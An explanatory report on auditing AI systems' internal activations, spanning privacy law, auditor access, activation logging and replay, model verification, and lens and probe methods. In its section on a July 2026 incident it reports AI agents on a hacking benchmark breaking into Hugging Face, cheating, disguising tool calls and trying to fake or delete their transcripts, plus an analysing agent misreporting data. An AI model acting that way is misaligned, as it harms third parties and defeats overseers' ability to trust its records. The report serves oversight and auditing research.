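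The second condition excludes results that only help to complete a task. In Bonta and Lee's example, a business combines a customer's details with postal data to work out a nine-digit zip code for a delivery. If it then deletes the code and doesn't use it to predict anything about the customer, the business has nothing to disclose. Many of a network's intermediate results resemble the zip code. A shopping assistant may work out that a customer writes in Spanish only to reply in Spanish. If it works out that she is probably pregnant and recommends different products as a result, the purpose is much closer to profiling.

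It is less clear whether the business *holds* that second inference. An activation normally exists only while the network processes the text, unless someone saves it. Bonta and Lee wrote about inferences that a business can store and sell, such as "homeowner" or "likely voter", and did not consider a conclusion that affects what a customer sees and then disappears.

The opinion is an interpretation by the Attorney General's office and doesn't bind the courts. The Act doesn't apply to government bodies or nonprofit organisations, and it has exceptions for some credit and banking information that other privacy laws cover, so a rejected loan applicant might not benefit. The Act also doesn't force businesses to reveal trade secrets. Bonta and Lee distinguish the algorithm, which may be secret, from its conclusions about a particular person, which the business normally has to disclose. A business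 that refuses to disclose them must do more than call them a trade secret; it must explain why it is refusing.

### Information inside a trained model

At the Irish regulator's request, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, considered whether a model itself can contain personal data. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concerns what the weights, the numbers that training fixes, retain about people in the training data. Activations differ from weights because the network computes them afresh for each input, but they raise the same problem of deciding whether numbers that nobody can read directly contain information.

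The Board concluded that a model may not be anonymous even if it stores no ordinary records. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights, and information can relate to a person even in a form that only a machine can read. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training data, or obtain it through queries, even by accident.

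The Board says regulators should assess that likelihood by considering the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time, available technology and other information they might have. Regulators may reach different conclusions about a public model, which strangers can attack in unknown ways, and an internal one that only employees can use.

The legal test excludes readers that are too expensive or unlikely, whereas Sutter and colleagues' theorem calls for an auditor to exclude readers powerful enough to compute the result themselves. A cheap and powerful reader could pass the legal test and still report something the model never computed. The EDPB also accepts that personal data extracted from a model may be *inaccurate*, because the model inferred it statistically. That makes sense for privacy, since a false statement about a named person can harm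 them, but it means that the extracted data need not be something the model correctly recorded.

Whether a model legally counts as anonymous can also change while the model stays the same. The Board tells regulators to consider technological developments, so new tools for reading a model's internal computations could weaken an old claim of anonymity. It adds that withstanding well-known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. The company has to document its case, and if a regulator can't confirm that the company's protective measures worked, it may find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

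### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data so that the same file could be personal data for a company able to identify the people in it, but not for a company that couldn't. *EU member states leaked digital omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), links the proposal to a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. The Court had confirmed that pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, can be personal data in certain circumstances. The Commission's explanatory text, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), would have treated identification as unlikely when the law prohibited it or when it took disproportionate time, cost and labour.

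The EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor objected that the amendment misstated the ruling and that guidelines would better handle the questions it raised, according to *Digital Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The member states' draft of 20 February 2026 removed the new definition. A Council of the European Union note for a meeting on 24 April attributes the deletion to the position of most delegations. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights campaign group EDRi, adds that a proposal to weaken Article 22, the basis of the SCHUFA ruling, disappeared from an early draft. On 11 June, the privacy changes were still before the Council and the latest text had the new definition deleted, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

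The amendment might have helped a storage company that kept another firm's activations and had no way to identify the people they concerned. It would have done less for a lender that saved activations under applicants' account numbers, because the lender knows who the applicants are even if it can't read the activations.

Article 12 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, including events that help identify risks and monitor the system. Under Article 19, providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Neither article mentions activations, so a provider could probably comply without saving any. The Act's definition of an AI system refers to "outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". This phrase more naturally describes what the system emits, though someone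 could argue that an internal score is a prediction.

Most companies don't yet have to keep these logs. Negotiators provisionally agreed on 7 May 2026 to amend the Act and postpone its high-risk duties, according to Truth on the Market. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, including credit scoring of individuals, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

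### How the rules differ

The table applies each rule to the lending example. The last column is an interpretation, since no court has ruled on such a case.

| Rule | What it turns on | A risk score that never leaves a lender's network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SCHUFA (CJEU) | Effect: how strongly someone relies on the score | The refusal is already a decision; the score matters as part of the explanation |
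| Dun & Bradstreet Austria (CJEU) | The procedure that the company actually applied | The lender must explain the refusal, but might not need to read the activations |
| California opinion (Bonta and Lee) | The purpose of the inference, and whether the business holds it | Open to a request if the lender keeps it as part of a profile and no exception for financial data applies |
| Opinion 28/2024 (EDPB) | The likelihood that someone could extract the information | By analogy, a saved activation may be personal data if someone could realistically read it and link it to the applicant |
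| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Whether the use is high-risk | The system must log events, with no express duty to save the score |

One rule can cover a result that another does not. Suppose a shop's network infers that a customer is pregnant but doesn't use the inference, and the shop saves the activation. The inference has no effect on her, so the reasoning in SCHUFA doesn't apply, and California's profiling condition isn't met either. A rule based on extraction might still cover it. If the network instead uses the inference to choose what to show her and the shop saves nothing, the inference affects her, but there is no stored copy to disclose.

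However, a company that deletes an activation can often recompute it by running the same version of the model on the customer's messages, if it has kept both. None of these rulings or opinions addresses whether being able to recreate a result amounts to holding it.

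## Getting access and a record that can be trusted

Recomputing an activation requires running the model that produced it, and hardly anyone outside the company that built a leading model can do that. Auditors first have to negotiate for access. They then need some assurance that the numbers they receive came from the system they are auditing and that enough records were kept.

### What each level of access allows

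In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that rigorous audits need more than black-box access, which only lets auditors send queries and analyse the replies. Later proposals keep returning to this argument. As far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading proprietary systems had relied almost entirely on black-box access. Casper and colleagues objected that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they tend to miss failures they didn't think to test for. A developer who knows the test questions can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues also didn't trust models' explanations of their own decisions.

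They proposed white-box access, including the ability to train the model further, and "outside-the-box" access to training data, code and internal documents. The levels of access differ as follows for someone looking for unreported results.

| What the auditor gets | What it can establish | What stays out of reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries and replies | What the system emits on the inputs the auditor tried | Every unreported result |
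| Word scores | How close the model came to choosing another word | Results that don't affect the next word, such as the silent "seven" |
| Weights and activations | Which results a reader can recover, and whether changing them changes behaviour | How training produced those results |
| Training data, code and documents | How the developer built and tested the model | What the network computed on a particular input |

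The names for these levels vary between papers. Casper and colleagues use "grey-box access" to mean a limited view of the internals, such as word probabilities or some of the activations. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it means having the logs, prompts and tool-call records of a deployed system without the model's internals. An audit described as grey-box may therefore have included some activations or none, so auditors should list each item they received.

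Companies have reason to be careful with activations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that activations and gradients can help a recipient reverse-engineer a model and perhaps recover its weights. Gradients measure how the output would shift if the internal numbers changed slightly. Companies usually address this risk by letting auditors work on their premises, or through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers. Casper and colleagues call an arrangement "de facto white-box" if auditors can run any analysis they like but can't copy the weights. Auditors can do almost any reading or intervention this way, because the weights only have to be in the computer's memory while the auditor works.

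In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much extra access to a model helps an auditor. They trained small detectors for three audit tasks, varying each detector's access to the model, number of queries and size. Access to the internals hardly helped when the task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups on average, because the outputs already contain that information. For that task, an auditor mainly needs more outputs.

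Internals mattered more for detecting lies in four open-weight language models. Goyal and colleagues scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5. The detectors averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no activations, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and activations from the layer nearest the output. Each further layer added 0.01 or less.

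An auditor would still need more than the last layer to answer most questions about internal results. In the painting experiment, an auditor with only the last layer would have missed the arithmetic. The detectors were also fairly specific to the kind of lie they had trained on. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on that kind but 0.67 on other kinds, and more access made them worse on some of those.

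### What access exists now

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described outside access to model internals as "currently highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before.

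Some outside reviewers get documents instead. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, five passages missing from the public version of a risk report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Such material helps a reviewer judge the company's reasoning, but it can't show what a network computed.

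The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models goes further, at least on paper. Companies sign it voluntarily to meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and the lead drafters assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies. According to the Future of Life Institute's edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must give their evaluation teams adequate access, including "as appropriate" access to activations, gradients and word scores. They must also give independent outside evaluators adequate access.

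The code therefore covers access to activations, but a company can argue that a particular evaluation doesn't need them. It can also skip outside evaluators if its model is sufficiently similar to one already judged safe, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. Signatories must tell the EU's AI Office in a report what access they gave, so the office can at least see who got activations.

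The European Commission can demand access to general-purpose models. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate them to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. Detailed rules for these evaluations came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may request the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and access to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model" under its *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026).

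That list doesn't name activations, but the state of a model during an interaction would most naturally include them, and permission to modify the state would cover interventions. The Commission may also ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, which matters at companies with teams whose job is to read activations. It can also make the company switch off logging of the inspection, and the inspectors then have to keep the record themselves. Only the Commission and the independent experts it appoints have these powers, so an auditor working for a bank or a newspaper can't use them.

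In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match the commitment. Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for external auditors. The terms "embedded" and "external" don't specify whether an evaluator or auditor may read activations. Goyal and colleagues expect embedded evaluators to have significant access but less independence than other auditors. It is safer to assume that neither group can read activations under the pledges or the accord until the terms of a particular engagement grant that access.

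### What to record

An auditor who arrives after the event depends on what someone chose to save, and saving every activation is expensive. Take a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per position, the dimensions of Llama 3.3 70B, and store each number in two bytes:

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes

That is about 1.3 MB per token, or 13 GB for a 10,000-token conversation. It covers only the residual stream after each layer, not the calculations inside the layers.

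At four bytes per token, the text of the same conversation takes up only 40 kB, over 300,000 times less. If the company has also kept the weights, it can recover the activations by replaying the logged tokens. Goyal and colleagues replayed existing transcripts through the models in their lie-detection study. A replay is usually faster than the original conversation because the model can process all the tokens together instead of writing them one at a time.

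Replaying also allows interventions, which need a running model. A stored activation can't show by itself that the network used a result.

For this to work, the log has to contain the exact tokens, including the system prompt, tool results and formatting markers that users never see. Plain text isn't enough, because a model can write the same words with different tokens, which changes the activations. The log should also identify the weights, any further training, the numerical precision, the software and hardware, and anything that altered the activations while the model ran.

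Even with all of this, a replay won't match the original to the last digit. Computers round as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, bfloat16, a common two-byte format, can represent only even whole numbers just above 256. Adding 1 to 256 therefore rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again, but adding the two 1s together first gives a total of 258. Chips usually add in a more precise format and round afterwards, so real discrepancies are much smaller, but they have the same cause. The order of addition can depend on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server was handling at the time.

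These differences usually stay small in a replay, because the log fixes every token. They matter much more if the auditor asks the model to answer the question again. A tiny difference can then change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer may change too. Models that send each token through only a few of many specialised subnetworks are also harder to replay, because rounding can change which subnetworks they use.

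Saving a summary of the activations takes less storage. Goyal and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens of a reply and reduced each layer to 256 numbers for their detectors. The summaries were good enough to detect lies, but averaging discards the position of each result, so they couldn't show where in a reply the model worked something out. Henry (2026) proposes something similar in the blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable*. He considers it infeasible to record everything a model computes and would instead use a probe that detects specific concepts as the model runs. The probe's scores would take almost no storage, but they would be useless to an auditor who later had a different question.

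It seems best to log the tokens from every run, keep the weights, and save full activations at a small random sample of positions as the model runs. Auditors can then compare a replay with the sample to see how far it drifts from the original and whether it used the wrong model. They can also repeat the replay a few times and distrust any reading that doesn't appear every time. Saving all activations makes sense mainly when the company is about to delete the model, or when the auditor doubts the company will cooperate later.

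### Checking which model ran

A replay through the wrong weights produces activations that look normal. A company could give auditors a better-behaved model than the one its customers use, or accidentally mix up two versions.

Goyal and colleagues used small classifiers trained on artificial data to study a related trick, in which a developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. A detector given only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. Averaged over all query numbers and detector sizes, its AUROC rose by 0.08 when it also received the raw score, by another 0.06 with the last hidden layer and by another 0.05 with the layer nearest the input. Layers near the input probably retain traces of the real query, and faking several layers consistently is harder than changing one answer. These gains are modest, and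 the researchers had trained the detector on examples of this exact trick.

Cryptography offers firmer evidence. The simplest step is for the company to publish a commitment to its weights before the audit. This can be a hash, a short string computed from the file that will almost certainly change if anyone alters a single weight. Publishing a hash takes little effort and stops the company from substituting another file unnoticed. But matching hashes only show that two files are the same, and the company might have used a different model to answer its customers.

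A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it carried out a stated calculation correctly on the committed file without revealing the file's contents. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs in a system called ZKAUDIT. The company first commits to its training data and weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor then proposes a function F, and the company publishes F(data, weights) with a proof that it computed the answer correctly.

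F might check whether the training data contains a copyrighted work. In principle, it could also run the model on a logged prompt and apply a fixed probe to one layer. The auditor would then receive a verified reading without seeing the weights or the activations, which would address much of the companies' worry about theft.

The difficulty is cost. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues put the cost of an audit as low as $10 for a simple recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. Anyone can check one of their proofs in about 10 milliseconds, but producing a proof for one training step on one image took 47.5 to 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. Those models are tiny compared with a leading language model, and proving gets more expensive as the calculation grows, so these figures don't show that a company could afford to prove a model's computation over a long conversation.

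ZKAUDIT reveals the model's architecture and doesn't protect against tampering with the training data before the company commits to it. It uses fixed-point arithmetic, so if a company serves its model in an ordinary floating-point format, the proof applies to a close copy of that model. A customer who gets an answer without a proof still can't tell which model produced it.

Activation fingerprints require less computation. With TOPLOC (Ong et al., 2025), the server saves a compact code based on the largest values in the last layer's activations as it answers. A verifier later replays the tokens and checks that the largest values agree closely enough, which takes roughly one extra pass through the text. But the verifier needs the weights, so an outsider without them has to trust someone who has them. The verifier also has to choose a tolerance that allows for rounding but still catches a compressed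 or slightly retrained copy of the model. A match covers only the layer that the server fingerprinted.

Some processors can keep the weights encrypted in memory and sign a statement of what software they have loaded. If that software also checks the hash of the weights, an outsider can confirm which model the machine is running. The EU's code lists this kind of hardware as a security measure against theft of the weights, not as evidence for auditors. This method avoids the heavy computation of a zero-knowledge proof, but the company has to run its service on suitable chips. The auditor also has to trust the chip maker and assume that customers' requests went only through those machines.

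All of this concerns where a number came from. A company could prove that its committed model produced a certain activation and that a stated probe scored it 0.9 for deception, even if the probe was reacting to the word "lie" in the prompt.

### An inquiry that relied on transcripts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a hacking benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents' behaviour. Their findings appeared in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

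The investigators' two main sources were a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing a single agent's actions and raw chain of thought, and a copy of an unsanctioned message board on which the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The investigators could request more data, and OpenAI supplied it several times, but they couldn't collect it from OpenAI's systems themselves.

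They also couldn't run the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to researchers, including its own. METR wants investigators of such incidents to be able to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

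METR does not list activations among its data sources, and Henry found no use of the word "activation" in the 91-page document. When METR describes the agents' reasoning, it means what they wrote in their chains of thought.

That was good evidence for much of the inquiry, because the agents wrote openly about cheating on the benchmark and the investigators could trace messages back to the agents that sent them. It was weaker on whether the agents took active steps to conceal what they did, which was one of the seven questions METR and OpenAI had agreed on. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, and they worked on ways to fake, edit or delete them. METR estimates that over 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately disguised tool calls, in which the agent ran a different command from the one it appeared to run. Every case the investigators found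 was small and obvious, but they couldn't rule out that some agents had succeeded in altering their logs.

The investigators' method for testing whether their data was complete would also suit an audit of activations. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then took 100 random messages, looked for the action that had produced each one, and estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

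Nobody could read all the material in six days, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on AI agents to analyse it, using roughly $400,000 of credits from OpenAI. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR reports that one of the analysing agents described nonexistent differences between two datasets, and that it couldn't rule out deliberate deception. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the chains of thought. METR states that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

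If OpenAI still has the encrypted model, a later investigation could replay the transcripts through it and read the activations. At the dimensions used above, every million tokens would produce about 1.3 TB of activations, so the investigators would have to choose a limited number of moments to examine, such as when an agent decided to join the attack. They would also have to avoid replaying across gaps in the transcripts, because that would give activations for a text the agent never processed. Most of the transcripts are missing some of the agent's activity, partly because the software containers the agents worked in had reset.

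## Reading activations with lenses, probes and sparse autoencoders

After replaying a transcript through the right model, an auditor still has to interpret the activations. Methods for reading them differ mainly in how much the auditor has to know beforehand. A lens produces a list of words for any activation. A linear probe tests for one property, and someone first has to collect examples with and without it. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into thousands of recurring parts, which someone then has to label.

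### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020, takes the unembedding matrix W_U, which the model uses after its last layer, and applies it to an activation h from an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

The logit lens gives the word probabilities that the model would produce if all the remaining layers added nothing. It needs no training, so it is a sensible method to try first on any open model. It assumes that middle layers represent words in the same way as the last layer. This is roughly true near the end of the network, because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, but less true in earlier layers.

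*J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face explainer, shows the effect on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The explainer shows results from layer 15 up. In the lower layers of that range, the logit lens gave ordinary continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. When the logit lens fails completely, it tends to produce fragments. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a question that required it to identify Mars as an intermediate step, and the lens produced "vah" and "valea" from layers in the first 58% of the network's depth.

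The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a correction for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(A · h + b))

Training adjusts the tuned lens's matrix A and vector b until its readout matches the model's final word probabilities as closely as possible. The tuned lens is therefore the right choice for finding how early the final answer becomes predictable.

The tuned lens is a poor choice for finding intermediate results, because it is trained to predict the answer. On the Mars question, whose answer was "red", it gave "red" from 38% of the depth onwards and pushed "Mars" down the list. Gurnee and colleagues also found that in roughly the first third of the network, almost all of its advantage over the logit lens came from b, which is the same for every input. A plausible word at those depths may therefore have little to do with the activation. An auditor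 should be suspicious if one word tops the list through many layers, or if the words stay the same when the prompt changes.

### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, also inserts a matrix before the unembedding, but the matrix comes from measuring the effects of small changes. Suppose someone adds a small vector δ to the activation at layer ℓ and position t. The later layers carry the change forward, and the final-layer vector at the same or a later position t′ shifts by approximately

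Δh_final,t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) · δ

The expression in brackets is a matrix called the Jacobian. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final vector per unit of change in one number of the activation. The Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt, because the effect of a change depends on what else the model is processing. The J-lens uses its average over many prompts, all starting positions t and all positions t′ from t onwards:

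J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h))

If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

Including later positions matters because models often retrieve information before they use it. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model looks up "basketball" at the word "Jordan", although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. A measure of effects on the next word alone would therefore give "basketball" little weight.

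Averaging over contexts separates the words a model could output from the words it is about to output. Strengthening the concept "spider" makes "eight" more likely in a question about legs and "web" more likely in a sentence about what spiders spin. These effects depend on the context, so they tend to shrink in the average. Strengthening "spider" also makes the word "spider" somewhat more likely in many contexts, and that effect remains after averaging.

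### An example with two numbers and three words

Take a model whose activations have only two numbers and whose vocabulary is "spider", "eight" and "web". Its unembedding matrix has one row per word:

- spider: (1, 0)
- eight: (0, 1)
- web: (0, −1)

A word's score is the first number in its row times the first number in the vector, plus the second times the second. At some middle layer the activation is h = (1, 3). The logit lens gives "spider" a score of 1, "eight" 3 and "web" −3. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.12, 0.88 and 0.002, so the readout is "eight". (The example leaves out the norm step, which would not change the order here.)

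Now suppose that the Jacobians in two contexts, written row by row, are:

- question about legs: J₁ = [0, 1; 1, 2]
- sentence about spinning: J₂ = [0, 1; 1, −2]

Multiplying h by J₁ gives (3, 7), for which the top word is "eight". Multiplying it by J₂ gives (3, −5), for which the top word is "web". The average of the two matrices is

J = [0, 1; 1, 0]

and J · h = (3, 1). "Spider" now scores 3, "eight" 1 and "web" −1, or about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 as probabilities. The middle layer stored "spider" mainly in its second number, where the final layer stores "eight" and "web". The logit lens misread it for that reason, and the averaged Jacobian corrected for the change.

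The effects on "eight" and "web" cancel exactly here because the example has only two contexts with opposite effects. Real effects don't cancel so neatly. If a concept makes a related word more likely in nearly every context, that word will remain after averaging and appear in the readout too.

### Fitting and using the lens

A backward pass calculates how much each earlier number in the network affected one number in the final vector. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these effects across a thousand text sequences of 128 tokens each, which takes one backward pass per sequence for every number in the final vector. A model with 4,096 numbers per position would need about four million backward passes, though computers can run many at once. Averaging across ten sequences was enough to beat the logit lens and the tuned lens on the researchers' tests, and it takes a hundredth of the work.

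Those tests used six sets of prompts that each required a known intermediate result, such as "Mars". The J-lens ranked the intermediates higher than the other lenses on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets and substantial on four. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next word, which the researchers consider an advantage. All the intermediates were single-token words, so the tests could not measure how the lens performs on longer names.

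Each reading with a fitted lens takes one matrix multiplication per layer, followed by the usual unembedding. Tracking only a few words can take even less computation. *Anthropic's J-lens* (2026), a research engineer's compute analysis, found that monitoring a short list of words as a model writes adds almost nothing to the computation needed to run it.

The calculation for one word is simple. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes it as

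score(w) = (d_w · h) / r

where d_w is a fixed direction for the word w, and r is a scale that is the same for every word at that position. An auditor can therefore use d_w as a ready-made detector for a concept with a one-word name. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) extends this to groups of words, adding up the probability that the lens gives each group and averaging the logarithm over layers 24 to 58 of 63. The study took that range from Gurnee and colleagues' results on Claude, so it couldn't pick the layers that best fitted its own labels. *U-Space* (2026), which uses an averaged Jacobian to study uncertainty, likewise reads every model at two-thirds of its depth.

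The readouts are noisy in early layers and switch to the next word in the last few. Gurnee and colleagues also couldn't interpret some readouts from the middle layers. Names that take several tokens appear as fragments, such as "black" for "blackmail" and "phot" for "photosynthesis".

Gurnee and colleagues' template lens handles some of these longer names. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that led up to the word and stopped just before it. The researchers averaged the model's activations at the ends of these passages, subtracted the average for all words, and adjusted for directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. The lens produced "blackmail" where the J-lens had produced "black" and "ext". But it sometimes jumps to the final answer, as the tuned lens does, and a few irrelevant words appear in a large share of its readouts. Building it also takes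 a few hundred runs of the model per word.

### The J-space

The rows of W_U · J_ℓ are the J-lens vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. In the small example, they are (0, 1) for "spider", (1, 0) for "eight" and (−1, 0) for "web". The activation (1, 3) is three times the "spider" vector plus the "eight" vector. No combination of the three vectors with nonnegative weights gives (0, −2), so the lens can't express that activation in terms of tokens.

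A real model has far more vocabulary tokens than numbers per position, so combinations of J-lens vectors could reproduce practically any activation. That would make the decomposition as uninformative as an unrestricted decoder. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with non-negative weights.

*J-Space* chose 25 by adding J-lens vectors to a reconstruction one at a time until the next one helped less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically happened at about 25 vectors. With that many vectors, the lens can express at most 10% of the variance, excluding what 25 random directions would explain. *J-Space* notes that this does not mean the J-space occupies 10% of the model's dimensions.

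A count of 25 vectors also overstates the number of separate thoughts. When Gurnee and colleagues had a model read a list of animals, the readout after the first word, "shark", already included "whale", "fish" and "submarine". With lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present at any comma across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two at a single layer. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) suggest that reading through output tokens may inflate the count, because several tokens can describe one object or scene. An auditor who finds "whale" in a readout should therefore hesitate to conclude that the model considered a whale.

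### What outsiders make of the J-lens

Anthropic invited the first outside assessments, one from Dehaene and Naccache and one from Nanda. Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired much of the work, and they exchanged comments with the Anthropic team while the paper was still being revised. Nanda leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team and received an advance draft. Neither commentary is fully independent, although Nanda's includes new experiments.

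His team fitted a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B with 25 text sequences and found that this was fairly easy and took little compute. They also fitted one to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight high-end chips, using four sequences, though they didn't check the result very thoroughly. Others have since made lenses for more open models. Neuronpedia (2026) hosts an interactive version, and a collection called *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* covers eight models. *J-Space* found "spiders" at layer 21 of Gemma, five layers before the logit lens gave anything similar. These results are good evidence that the lens produces sensible words on models other than Claude, although those words can still be wrong.

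The Qwen work also showed that the readout depends on the vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". Nanda's team saw these phrases in readouts on ambiguous text, such as a line of verse that at first looked like prose. Nanda suspects that English-language models represent something similar, which the J-lens can't show because no single English token expresses it. The team describes these results as preliminary.

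Nanda considers the J-lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses and less useful for confirming them. He was most impressed by a case in which an auditing system gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Claude ignored the results in its reply and described invented research progress instead. The J-lens readout at the search results included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests the model took them for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text it reads. Nanda writes that he wouldn't have thought of this explanation on a first reading. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives, and wants more data on how often this happens.

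There is less agreement about why the J-lens works. Nanda contrasts it with linear regression, which learns what usually accompanies a concept by the final layer, including anything that later layers work out from it. A Jacobian measures the effect of a tiny change, which in his view is too small to set off that further processing. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, complicate this account. They show that if activations followed a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional version of a bell curve, the averaged Jacobian would equal the best-fitting regression slope:

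E[J_f(h)] = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

Here f(h) is the average final-layer vector at the current and later positions, and Cov measures how quantities vary together. If activations were Gaussian, the Jacobian would have no advantage over a regression with the same target. Real activations aren't Gaussian, and the tuned lens is trained to match a different target, the model's output at the current position. Either difference could explain why the two lenses behave so differently.

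Yan and colleagues, most of whom work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, also suggest that early layers are noisy because one matrix approximates the rest of the network less accurately when more layers remain. But the early layers may also contain less that a lens could put into words. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by feeding a model blends of two country names and tracking the activations without the J-lens. The activations changed smoothly with the blend in early layers, but from about 38% of the network's depth they switched sharply to one country or the other. J-lens readouts start to make sense at about the same depth, so the change probably isn't only an artefact of the lens.

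Yan and colleagues tried to improve the lens by keeping only the pairs of positions where a change at one had the largest effect on the other. On Qwen3-8B, they counted the combinations of layer and position where a correct intermediate concept reached the top ten words. Keeping the strongest 20% of pairs raised the average count from 18.7 to 22.1, but keeping only the strongest 1% lowered it to 16.5. They didn't count how often irrelevant concepts reached the top ten, so the filtered lens may also produce more false positives. They describe the work as unfinished.

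### Linear probes

A linear probe is a better choice when the auditor has one definite question and enough examples to train on. Suppose the question is whether a customer has asked for a refund. The auditor collects messages that ask for one and messages that don't, runs the model on each, and saves the activation h at a chosen layer and position. Training then finds weights w and an offset b so that

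p = σ(w · h + b)

is close to 1 for refund requests and close to 0 for other messages. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

The auditor needs a threshold to turn p into a yes-or-no answer, and it need not be 0.5. An auditor who can accept one false alarm per hundred ordinary messages can score a fresh set of them and choose the threshold that 99% of the scores fall below. The false alarm rate may be quite different for other kinds of messages.

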